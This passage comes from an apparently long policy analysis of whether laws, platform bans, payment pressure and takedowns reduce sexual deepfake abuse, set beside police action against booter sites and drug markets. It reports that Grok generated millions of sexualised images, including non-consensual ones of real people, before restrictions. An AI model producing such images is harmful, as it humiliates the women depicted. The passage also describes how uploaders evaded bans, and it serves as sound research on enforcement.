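The figures for MrDeepfakes are not lifetime totals either, because Han and colleagues collected them about 18 months before the site closed. The 1,880 contributors are only the people who uploaded videos, and the site's forum had another 43,350 posts. An upload to MrDeepfakes was a video, whereas a post on site A may be one picture or a link to someone else's file.

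Comparing the sizes of websites does not show whether posting grew overall. It grew only if the extra posts elsewhere outnumbered the ones that would have appeared on MrDeepfakes. Users of MrDeepfakes uploaded an average of roughly 140 videos a week from 2018 to late 2023. The rate had risen a lot since 2021, but it would have had to reach five times that average to match the 737 extra posts on site A alone, so an overall increase is plausible.

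The extra posts don't necessarily mean that people made more deepfakes, because some may contain old videos that members had saved from MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not look at the images, so they could not tell new fakes from copies. Visits to nudify sites, a rough check on whether more people were making images, hardly changed. Indicator found that visits to ten leading sites were 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier.

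The study did not measure audiences either. Site A shows its deepfake subforum only to registered users, so a woman's colleagues are less likely to come across a fake of her there than on a public video site. If far fewer people now see the images, the closure helped the women in them even though posting increased.

### A law that nobody had yet enforced

The results suggest that passing a law is not enough, but the law had barely come into force during the study. The first conviction under it came in April 2026, about six months after the data end. People who posted deepfakes during the study faced a possible federal sentence, but they were almost no more likely to be caught than before. If the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, as Nagin argues, a law like that should have little effect.

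Comments on 4chan fit this explanation. In data from June to November 2025, Medeiros and colleagues found that many members knew about the new laws but were not worried about them. Some thought the site's moderators would not act either.

A few members changed their behaviour. One said he shared images in groups on an encrypted messaging app because the law did not technically cover that, and one of the ten most prominent named users also took part in private groups. The law may have changed where they posted without stopping them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's counts leave out posts in such groups, so total sharing may have risen by more than the public figures show.

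If fear of American law had strongly influenced where people posted, they would probably have preferred sites beyond its reach. The rise in posts on Site A fits this, since the site appears to ignore removal requests and its records point to Belize. But posts also rose on 4chan, which is registered as a business in the United States and tells people how to request removals.

The study provides even less evidence on whether punishing suppliers would work better, and its results give no reason to prefer tool offences to image offences, or the reverse. The Act does not make it a crime to share models or write guides, so people who had taught others on MrDeepfakes could continue elsewhere without new legal risk. The site's closure did remove a place to learn, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer beginners learned to make deepfakes afterwards.

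### After the takedown duty began

Enforcement became more serious in 2026. In May, platforms had to start removing reported images within 48 hours. In June, American authorities seized two domains used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, and French police arrested someone in Nice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. These were the first domains the United States had seized under the Act. Anyone running a similar site now has more reason to fear seizure or arrest, even abroad.

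Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of posts for the months since then. A repeat of the study would have the same difficulty separating the effects of the takedown duty and the seizure, which came only about three weeks apart.

Researchers could partly get around this by comparing sites. The takedown duty should matter more on site B, which appears to comply with removal requests, than on site A. It should hardly matter on 4chan, where posts disappear within days. News of an arrest could frighten users of all three. Researchers would also need to count the people who stop posting as well as the posts that remain, because a site can delete images without deterring the people who uploaded them. On 4chan they would have to count posts on several boards, because the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues followed moved to a different board in November 2025. Such a move changes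 the count on a single board even if the law has no effect.

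## What happened when companies withdrew models, apps and payment services?

A company can withdraw a tool from all its users in a day, but copies or substitutes have usually followed. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people in 2025, and within about two months users had put more than 5,000 of them back online elsewhere. How much abuse such withdrawals prevent is uncertain, because researchers have mostly counted downloads, visits and forum comments, and nobody has counted the same kind of image before and after a withdrawal.

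### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in spring 2025 but kept its models of real people. It only stopped users from earning money from those models and made them harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

That did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. From May 23, users could no longer buy the site's virtual currency by card or start new memberships (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Before the end of the month, Civitai banned all models of real people. In its announcement, it blamed an "increasingly strict regulatory landscape" and cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had just signed (404 Media).

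The payment companies probably mattered more than the Act. Civitai had started restricting these models before the Act became law, and it still needed a new card processor, which might well have objected to them. But the Act may also have contributed, because Civitai hosts millions of pictures and the Act's takedown duty gave it a reason to avoid the whole subject. If so, a law about images led a host to delete tools that the law doesn't cover, and a stricter image law can reduce the supply of tools even without a tool offence.

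Payment companies have this power only over businesses that depend on them, and the pressure seems to work best on companies that want to stay respectable. Another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025 under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Many nudify sites have avoided such pressure by disguising card payments or taking cryptocurrency.

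The 50,000 deleted models outnumber the 33,804 adapters of real people that Wagner and Cetinic counted on Civitai in January. Growth explains most of the difference, since users were adding about 2,400 celebrity models a month at the end of 2024. At that rate, they would have added about 12,000 more by late May.

### More than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face

Civitai's users had time to prepare for the ban. They began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the site first announced changes, and uploaders had a short period after the ban before their models disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a channel with hundreds of members and a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches.

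The copies had names such as "Test model", so someone who searched Hugging Face for an actress would not find them. A separate website matched the old names to the new addresses. People who knew about that website could find the models almost as easily as before, but a beginner who had browsed Civitai now needed someone to tell him where to look. Removing models from an open host may therefore make teachers more important, because they know where the copies are.

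Hugging Face could have found the copies despite their neutral names. Civitai recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, and a journalist found the copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and their fingerprints. This method finds only exact copies, since any change to a file changes its fingerprint, but it would have worked against people copying files in bulk.

Five thousand is 10% of 50,000, but the true share that survived is probably higher. The journalist searched only one host, through one index, about two months after the ban, and other people will have kept copies on their own computers or shared them privately.

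### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some models after journalists sent it a list of web addresses in July 2025. It left others up and did not close the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson asked people to report anything else they found.

The company could have closed the accounts of the few users who seemed to have uploaded much of the celebrity collection. This would have taken far less work than judging thousands of files one by one. The company's rules already banned sexual content made "without explicit consent", though they did not explicitly ban models of real people.

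A year later, critics had turned to Spaces, the tools that people can run on Hugging Face's website. After an audit found almost no safeguards there, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the precautions some developers took, but said it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan repeated both statements in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) and asked how many tools the company had removed. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

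Hugging Face may be right that it can't inspect everything people type into its 1.5 million Spaces (AI Forensics, 2026), but it could test the tools instead. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a way to do so. As well as detecting nudity, the test has to check whether the result still shows the person in the original photograph, because some people make explicit pictures with consent.

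A test that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless Spaces would produce about 15,000 false alarms if the company ran it on all 1.5 million. Testing only popular image editors first would keep the number of errors manageable and cover the tools that most people use.

By late 2026, Hugging Face still seemed to act mainly when outsiders pointed out a problem. In November, after Nvidia bought the company, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. Those models do a different kind of harm, but the company's response resembled the one in July 2025. The EU's new tool ban gives regulators a stronger way to demand more action.

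### More talk of tools on 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, adapters and other resources rose briefly on 4chan in July and August 2025, after Civitai's ban. They suggest that the sharing may have moved there from Civitai.

Their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they cannot show whether people mentioned tools more often after it. The comparison with June is also misleading if the monthly figures are simple totals, because the June data cover only 22 days. If the number of mentions were the same every day, July's total would still be 41% higher than June's. But the short month cannot explain why mentions fell again after August, so something probably did change that summer.

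Civitai's ban is only one possible explanation. MrDeepfakes had closed in May, removing a large forum for discussing tools, and Tensor.Art introduced restrictions in July.

It is also unclear whether more mentions meant that tools had become easier to get. One member wrote in July that, since Civitai's ban, people had been forced to make new private adapters. He was downloading one of an actress but could not find adapters of two other celebrities. His comment added to the number of mentions, even though the ban had made adapters harder for him to get. Researchers could learn more by counting how often people who asked for a file received one that worked.

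The ban did not lead to an obvious fall in posting. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posts on three other sites stayed above the predicted level, on average, until September 2025. Posting might have grown faster without the ban, but any effect was too small to reverse the trend.

### How many deleted models survive?

Many deleted models were still available in early 2026. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang report that 98.7% of the sexual models users pointed to on a 4chan board were in a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once.

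The 63% is the share of surviving models that a host had once deleted. The researchers collected only links that still worked, so their data leaves out models that had vanished completely and cannot be used to work out what share of deleted models survive.

The two figures can differ widely. The 4chan users pointed to about 1,430 sexual models on the archive, and 63% of those is about 900. If hosts had deleted 1,000 sexual models in total, those 900 would give a survival rate of 90%, but if hosts had deleted 50,000, the rate would be less than 2%. Neither percentage is an estimate of the real survival rate, because the archive probably holds other deleted models that nobody on the board mentioned.

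To measure how many deleted models survived, researchers would have to start with a list of them and look for each one. The search for Civitai's models on Hugging Face came closer to this, so its minimum of 10% is more informative than the 63%.

Cui, Wu and Zhang conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. That makes sense for new models, since nobody can archive a file that was never published. For existing models, their data also suggest targeting the archives. If nearly all the links on a board lead to the same archive, closing it would break those links at once. People who had kept the files could build another archive, but until they did, newcomers would have trouble finding the models.

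### What is one removal worth?

The totals from Hawkins and colleagues, almost 15 million downloads of almost 35,000 models, work out at about 430 downloads per model. If a host removes a model that would otherwise have had $D$ more downloads, and people replace a share $r$ of them with downloads of a copy or a similar model, the removal prevents

$$D\,(1-r)$$

With $D = 430$ and no replacement, removing one model prevents 430 downloads. If people replace 90% of those downloads, it prevents 43. Removing 50,000 models would then prevent more than two million downloads. Preventing even 43 seems worth the two minutes a moderator might spend on a file.

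The true number could be much lower, because 430 is an average of past downloads. Removing a model that has been online for two years may prevent few future downloads. A host prevents the most downloads by removing a model on the day someone uploads it.

The share of downloads that people replace is even harder to estimate. It may be much higher than the share of models that survive, because archivists are likely to save the popular ones first. Suppose a host deletes ten models, one with 3,400 expected downloads and nine with 100 each. If users re-upload only the popular one, they restore 10% of the models but 79% of the expected downloads.

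People can also switch to another model of the same woman. By Wagner and Cetinic's counts, Civitai had roughly two adapters for each real person depicted, so deleting only one might achieve very little. Civitai's ban avoided this problem by removing all adapters of real people together.

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of offenders. One person may download 50 models, or the same model twice, and the volunteers who archived Civitai's models downloaded thousands. Other people downloaded models for harmless uses. But a single download can supply many people if the downloader shares the file.

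Download counts also don't measure how many images people make. If one in ten of 430 downloaders makes 50 sexual images, the total is 2,150, but if one in 100 makes five, it is about 22. Nobody knows which estimate is closer. A man who cannot download an adapter may also use a nudify app instead, so the host may prevent a download without preventing the abuse.

### An app that could take back its credits

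In October 2025, the company behind the nudify app that Reddit users mentioned most changed its terms so that it could end its reward schemes and remove credits from users' accounts. Medeiros and colleagues don't report any outside pressure. The company may have wanted to stop users from opening each other's links to collect free credits.

Mentions of the app fell sharply when the terms changed, and most of the later ones came from people complaining that their credits had gone. This is fairly good evidence that people had been promoting the app for the rewards.

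But the amount of promotion does not measure how much people used the app. Existing customers could go on paying for images, and Medeiros and colleagues did not count how many did. They also report that some users moved to alternatives. Switching would have been easy for many promoters, since 27% of them already advertised more than one app, and some as many as 11.

Substitutes can appear quickly. In another Reddit discussion that month, a user asked what had happened to an app that no longer worked on the messaging service Telegram, and someone replied with a referral link to a different app. Ding and colleagues compare this pattern to a game of whack-a-mole. If every large app had withdrawn its rewards at the same time, promoters would have had less reason to switch.

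### Lawsuits, advertisements and national enforcement

Lawsuits against individual companies have not clearly reduced visits to nudify sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several sites in 2024, and in June 2025 Meta sued a company that had advertised a nudify app on its platforms. Yet ten leading sites received 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier, according to Indicator. The lawsuits may still have stopped some defendants or slowed the growth in traffic.

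Visits to any one site are a poor measure of success. One of the best-known nudify sites had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, about a million more than its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The ten sites together gained only about 400,000 in six months, so if this site was among them, the other nine probably lost traffic overall. A prosecutor who had sued one of those nine could have pointed to a fall in its traffic, even if its customers had only gone to a competitor.

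Meta's lawsuit against one advertiser did not stop others from advertising nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram. After September 10, 2025, Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools. Indicator had found more than 25,000 in total that year. These counts include only the advertisements that journalists found, so they cannot show whether the number rose or fell after the lawsuit. The other sellers were either not sufficiently deterred by the lawsuit or expected Meta to miss their advertisements. Meta can reject advertisements before anyone sees them, which would probably achieve more than suing advertisers afterwards.

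Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has also taken enforcement action against nudify services. To judge its effect, researchers would need to compare visits from Australia before and after the action, both to the targeted site and to its competitors. Worldwide traffic could hide the effect. If 3% of a site's visitors were Australian and the site blocked them all, its total traffic would fall by only 3%, which could easily be lost among normal monthly changes. Researchers would also have to allow for people who hide their location to get around the block.

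### Apple's new rule

By October 2026 Apple had banned apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-recognition software. Apple also added a rule against hiding harmful features during app review. The second rule could matter more, because a developer who expects Apple to reject a nudify app can submit an ordinary photo editor and turn on the undressing feature after approval.

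It is too early to know whether the new rules work. The easiest test would be to repeat the Tech Transparency Project's January 2026 search of Apple's and Google's app stores. If the number of apps found fell in Apple's store but not in Google's, the rules would be a likely reason.

Even if the store removed every nudify app, people could still reach nudify sites through a phone's browser. Removal should have more effect on someone who comes across an app while looking for a photo editor. CaraComp also notes that Grok is still available.

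### The restrictions on Grok

X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, after the chatbot's sexualised pictures caused an international scandal and while Britain's regulator, Ofcom, was investigating. Civitai's users restored its withdrawn models from an archive, but nobody outside X could do the same with the old version of Grok.

Cui, Wu and Zhang cite an estimate that Grok had produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. Fontana and colleagues' data from February and March work out at roughly 40 conversations a day that ended in a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Together, these figures seem to show a fall of more than 99.9%.

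However, the two figures measure different things. The first is an estimate of all sexualised images, whether or not the people in them had agreed. The second counts only public conversations that ended in non-consensual images of real people, and it misses some of those. The restrictions probably reduced the number of these images, but the figures cannot show by how much, only that the restrictions did not stop the abuse.

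A fair comparison would apply Fontana and colleagues' method to conversations from December 2025. If 30% of the conversations in which Grok produced an image had ended in this kind of abuse that month, and 3% did after the restrictions, the drop would be large even though the abuse continued.

Some people Grok refused may have gone to a nudify site. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue gives only a single total for the ten busiest sites from December to February, which can't show whether traffic changed after the restrictions began. Daily figures would help show whether it jumped when Grok started refusing requests. If it did, researchers should subtract the images people made elsewhere from the fall on Grok before describing it as a fall in abuse.

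## Which worked better against other crimes, pursuing suppliers or users?

No study has compared pursuing suppliers with pursuing users for sexual deepfakes, but police have tried both against websites that sell online attacks. Closing many of these websites at once cut attacks by roughly a third for six to ten weeks. Search adverts that warned potential customers seemed to work even better in Britain, but a later study of six other countries did not clearly confirm this. Sentencing individual suppliers has had no consistent effect, and there is hardly any evidence on the effects of punishing customers.

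### Websites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer or an internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. "Booters" are websites that sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Customers need no technical skill, and many use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games. Running a booter or buying an attack from one is illegal in most countries.

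*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks responded to police action. Booters often bounce their traffic off other people's badly configured servers, so researchers at the University of Cambridge set up decoys that looked like such servers and recorded attempts to misuse them. The recordings counted the crime itself, whereas studies of deepfakes have to rely on posts, visits and downloads. The decoys miss some kinds of attack, but the running totals booters publish on their own websites also showed large drops in attacks at the same times.

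The researchers predicted the number of attacks each week from the season and the long-term trend, then looked for periods when the real number was well below the prediction. They found five between June 2016 and April 2019 and matched each to an event:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
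| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domain names (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column is the fall multiplied by its duration. For example, a 30% fall lasting 13 weeks prevents as many attacks as stopping all of them for 3.9 weeks.

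The largest total came after HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. Its owner closed it after a phone call with an FBI agent. The booters could keep operating, but customers had more trouble finding them and lost a place to compare them. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018.

In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and took seven booters offline. Two of the three largest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks did not start growing again until March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller reduction after the same operation, possibly because it did not adjust for seasonal changes in attacks.

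Closing Webstresser alone achieved much less. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

The sentencing results are harder to interpret. Collier and colleagues attribute little of the 40% fall to the Mirai sentence, because the effect differed greatly between countries and other events may have disrupted the market at the time. That is reasonable, but some of the same doubt applies to the rest of the table. The researchers found the drops first and then looked for causes. About a dozen arrests, sentences and closures took place in under three years, so almost any drop would have happened close to one of them.

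Several other court sentences had no detectable effect. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* that arresting and sentencing key people did little lasting good because the business crosses so many borders.

### What happened when police came back

From December 2022, American, British and Dutch police tried again on a larger scale. The FBI seized the domain names of 48 booters, which took half of the market offline. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). That drop may overstate the effect of the takedown, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In two of the paper's four datasets, they had also fallen significantly the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

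Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the FBI seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and attacks did not measurably fall.

The first operation did drive out some suppliers, since 23 of the 48 never returned. One operator wrote the day after the seizures that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable. If he quit for this reason, he was deterred in the strict sense, because he could have replaced his domain name within hours, as other operators did. The suppliers who were easiest to frighten had probably left before the second operation, which would explain why it achieved so little.

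Visits to individual booter sites were a misleading measure of the operations' effect, as they can be for nudify apps. Vu and colleagues found that the booters that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. But the two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all the attacks that booters reported, had survived both operations, and new booters appeared.

Some customers were probably easier to stop than others. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried only one of them. The customers behind the rest tried several, so they already knew of alternatives. Hardly any customers used tools to hide their location, so most probably had little technical skill or did not expect the police to look for them.

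American authorities have kept closing booters, seizing more than 100 domain names and charging more than 11 people in the four years to April 2026, according to *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska. The office acknowledges in the same statement that booters have "continued to proliferate". Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, describes the September 2026 seizure of a booter with more than 550,000 users that had already lost a domain name in 2022.

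### Warning the customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both at 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the adverts ran, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

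Attacks on British targets stopped growing for seven or eight months, and the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. The researchers think the adverts mainly put off newcomers, many of whom believed that using a booter was effectively legal. If so, the adverts worked by teaching people the law, and would be less likely to deter those who already knew it.

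But this was one campaign in one country, and British police were also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries. They compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries without adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones.

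These results greatly weaken the case for adverts, but they do not show that adverts fail. The estimates are imprecise. Denmark's 27% fall, for example, was not statistically significant, and the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about half to a rise of 12%. The adverts also differed in that all the British ones warned about the law, while some of the later ones appealed to conscience, such as by asking gamers whether they wanted to spoil things for their friends. And a national campaign cannot reach attackers abroad. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands.

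Some evidence suggests that warnings work in settings closer to sexual deepfakes. Moneva and Leukfeldt describe an experiment in which some warning banners halved visits to a website for "barely legal" pornography. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), a study of people looking for child abuse material, summarises earlier findings that people stop more often when a warning mentions the police or the tracing of their internet address. But *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) cautions that the effect of Google's warnings may not last, and that such warnings miss more experienced users who search elsewhere.

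### Punishing the customers

The best chance to measure the effect of punishing booter users came in December 2016, when police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects. But HackForums had closed its booter section five weeks earlier and attacks were already unusually low, so nobody can tell from the attack totals whether the arrests contributed to the fall. Police have generally preferred to pursue operators because they believe most users are minors.

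In April 2026, police made a much larger attempt to reach users, sending more than 75,000 warning emails and letters in an operation involving 21 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They also took down 53 domains, so a fall in attacks could again be due to either the warnings or the takedowns. Police could separate the two effects by warning a random half of the users they had identified and waiting a few months before taking down any domains. If the booters' seized records then showed that the warned users made fewer purchases than the others, the warning would be the likely cause.

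### Drug markets and sexual advertising

Online drug markets have also recovered from closures. In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015), Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin tracked 16 markets for over two years and used customers' reviews to estimate sales. Trade recovered after the FBI closed Silk Road, the best-known market, in October 2013. The markets' combined sales were often $300,000 to $500,000 a day.

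Collier and colleagues summarise two later studies. In one, David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that a 2014 operation against several markets reduced the number of active dealers for about two months. Drug consumption fell by less, and there was no long-term effect on trade. In the other, Isak Ladegaard found that sales seemed to rise after high-profile sentences, possibly because more people learned from the news that the markets existed. Newspaper reports about a deepfake tool could have the same effect.

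Police have had some success making customers distrust the alternatives. In 2017, when one large drug market closed, many of its customers moved to another that Dutch police were secretly running. Britain's National Crime Agency later set up fake booters that warned people who registered. Vu and colleagues counted about 7,000 visits in two months, but the sites were mostly inactive after about a week.

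FOSTA, a US law passed in April 2018, made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and made websites easier to sue over sex trafficking. But the FBI seized Backpage, the dominant site for sexual advertising, five days before the president signed the law. The effects of the law and the seizure are therefore as hard to separate as those of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes.

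The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new offence only once. The market had split up, and some sites had moved abroad, where American investigators found it harder to obtain evidence. The law did influence Craigslist, a large company with a lot to lose, which closed its personal adverts after Congress passed the bill, saying it could not take the risk. Like Civitai's ban on models of real people, the closure also removed lawful material.

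### Chemicals that nobody can copy

Restricting supply should work best when the supply is physically limited. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects of the US government's 1995 shutdown of two major suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. They compared monthly prices, hospital admissions and arrests before and after, mostly in California.

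The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. Property and violent crime did not clearly fall.

The effect was much larger than that of any booter takedown, but it was mostly temporary. The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months, as producers found other sources.

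An adapter is far harder to restrict than a chemical, because one surviving copy can supply everyone. Nudify apps are more like chemicals, since the company keeps the model on its own servers and customers have nothing to use once the service closes. But a competitor can open quickly because it does not need scarce materials.

### Bans on hacking tools

The closest legal precedents for a deepfake tool offence are bans on hacking tools. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool intending it to be used for a computer crime, or believing it is likely to be. It also bans obtaining a tool to commit such a crime. Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, added in 2007, bans making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes.

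Prosecutors seldom use the British offence. Courts usually hear only a few dozen cases a year under the whole Computer Misuse Act, and most of those concern other offences. The teenager who ran the booter Titaniumstresser, which customers reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, was one of those convicted of supplying a tool. In April 2017 he was sentenced to 24 months in custody, later reduced to 21. This was a very strong case for a tool offence, and the press covered it widely, but his sentence does not coincide with any of the five drops that Collier and colleagues found.

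One conviction cannot show that the offence deters nobody, but nobody seems to have shown that either ban reduced the number of attacks.

The evidence that the bans harm legitimate work is also thin. Security researchers often need the same programs as criminals, since a tool that finds a weakness in a system can help the system's owner fix it. Some German developers withdrew their tools or moved them abroad when section 202c came in. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the ban does not cover a program merely because criminals could use it. That ruling protects researchers but makes the ban less useful against general-purpose tools. Deepfake laws face the same trade-off with image editors and general guides.

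### What carries over to deepfakes

The booter studies tell us more about nudify apps than about adapters, and how much they tell us depends on which similarities hold:

| Possible similarity | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps depend on hosting, payment and advertising, as booters do | Supported | Researchers have identified the companies that provide these services |
| Closed nudify apps would return as fast as booters | Assumed | Their owners can change providers easily, but nobody has measured a mass closure |
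| Many makers are young and unskilled, like booter users | Partly supported | Schools report pupils using the apps, but the ten offenders interviewed in Australia had an average age of 37 |
| Makers are unsure of the law, as many booter users were | Assumed for app users | Many 4chan members knew about the new laws, but app users may not |
| Cutting off adapters works like cutting off chemicals | Contradicted | Users put thousands of deleted models back online |

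If the first two similarities hold, governments should close many nudify apps at once, since closing a single app would probably achieve little, and remove the places where the apps advertise. They should expect a reduction lasting weeks and plan to repeat the operation.

Payment pressure might reduce sales even if the apps survive. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, argue that taking away convenient ways to pay can shrink booters. But the booter in the PayPal example probably stayed profitable, and many nudify sites already have ways around such restrictions. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* cites research showing that payment pressure had limited effects on other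 kinds of online content because sellers found other sources of income.

The British adverts seem to have worked by correcting a mistaken belief about the law, so whether similar warnings would deter people who make deepfakes depends on what those people believe. The warnings might work in the same way on a teenager who thinks a nudify app must be legal because he saw it advertised, but not on a forum member who already knows the law and doesn't expect the police to enforce it.

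A short interruption in supply may also do less to prevent deepfake abuse than to prevent booter attacks. A gamer who cannot find a booter tonight may lose interest because the match will be over tomorrow, as may someone who wants to try a nudify app on a whim. But a man who wants to humiliate his former partner can wait six weeks for another app to open, and the image will do her just as much harm.
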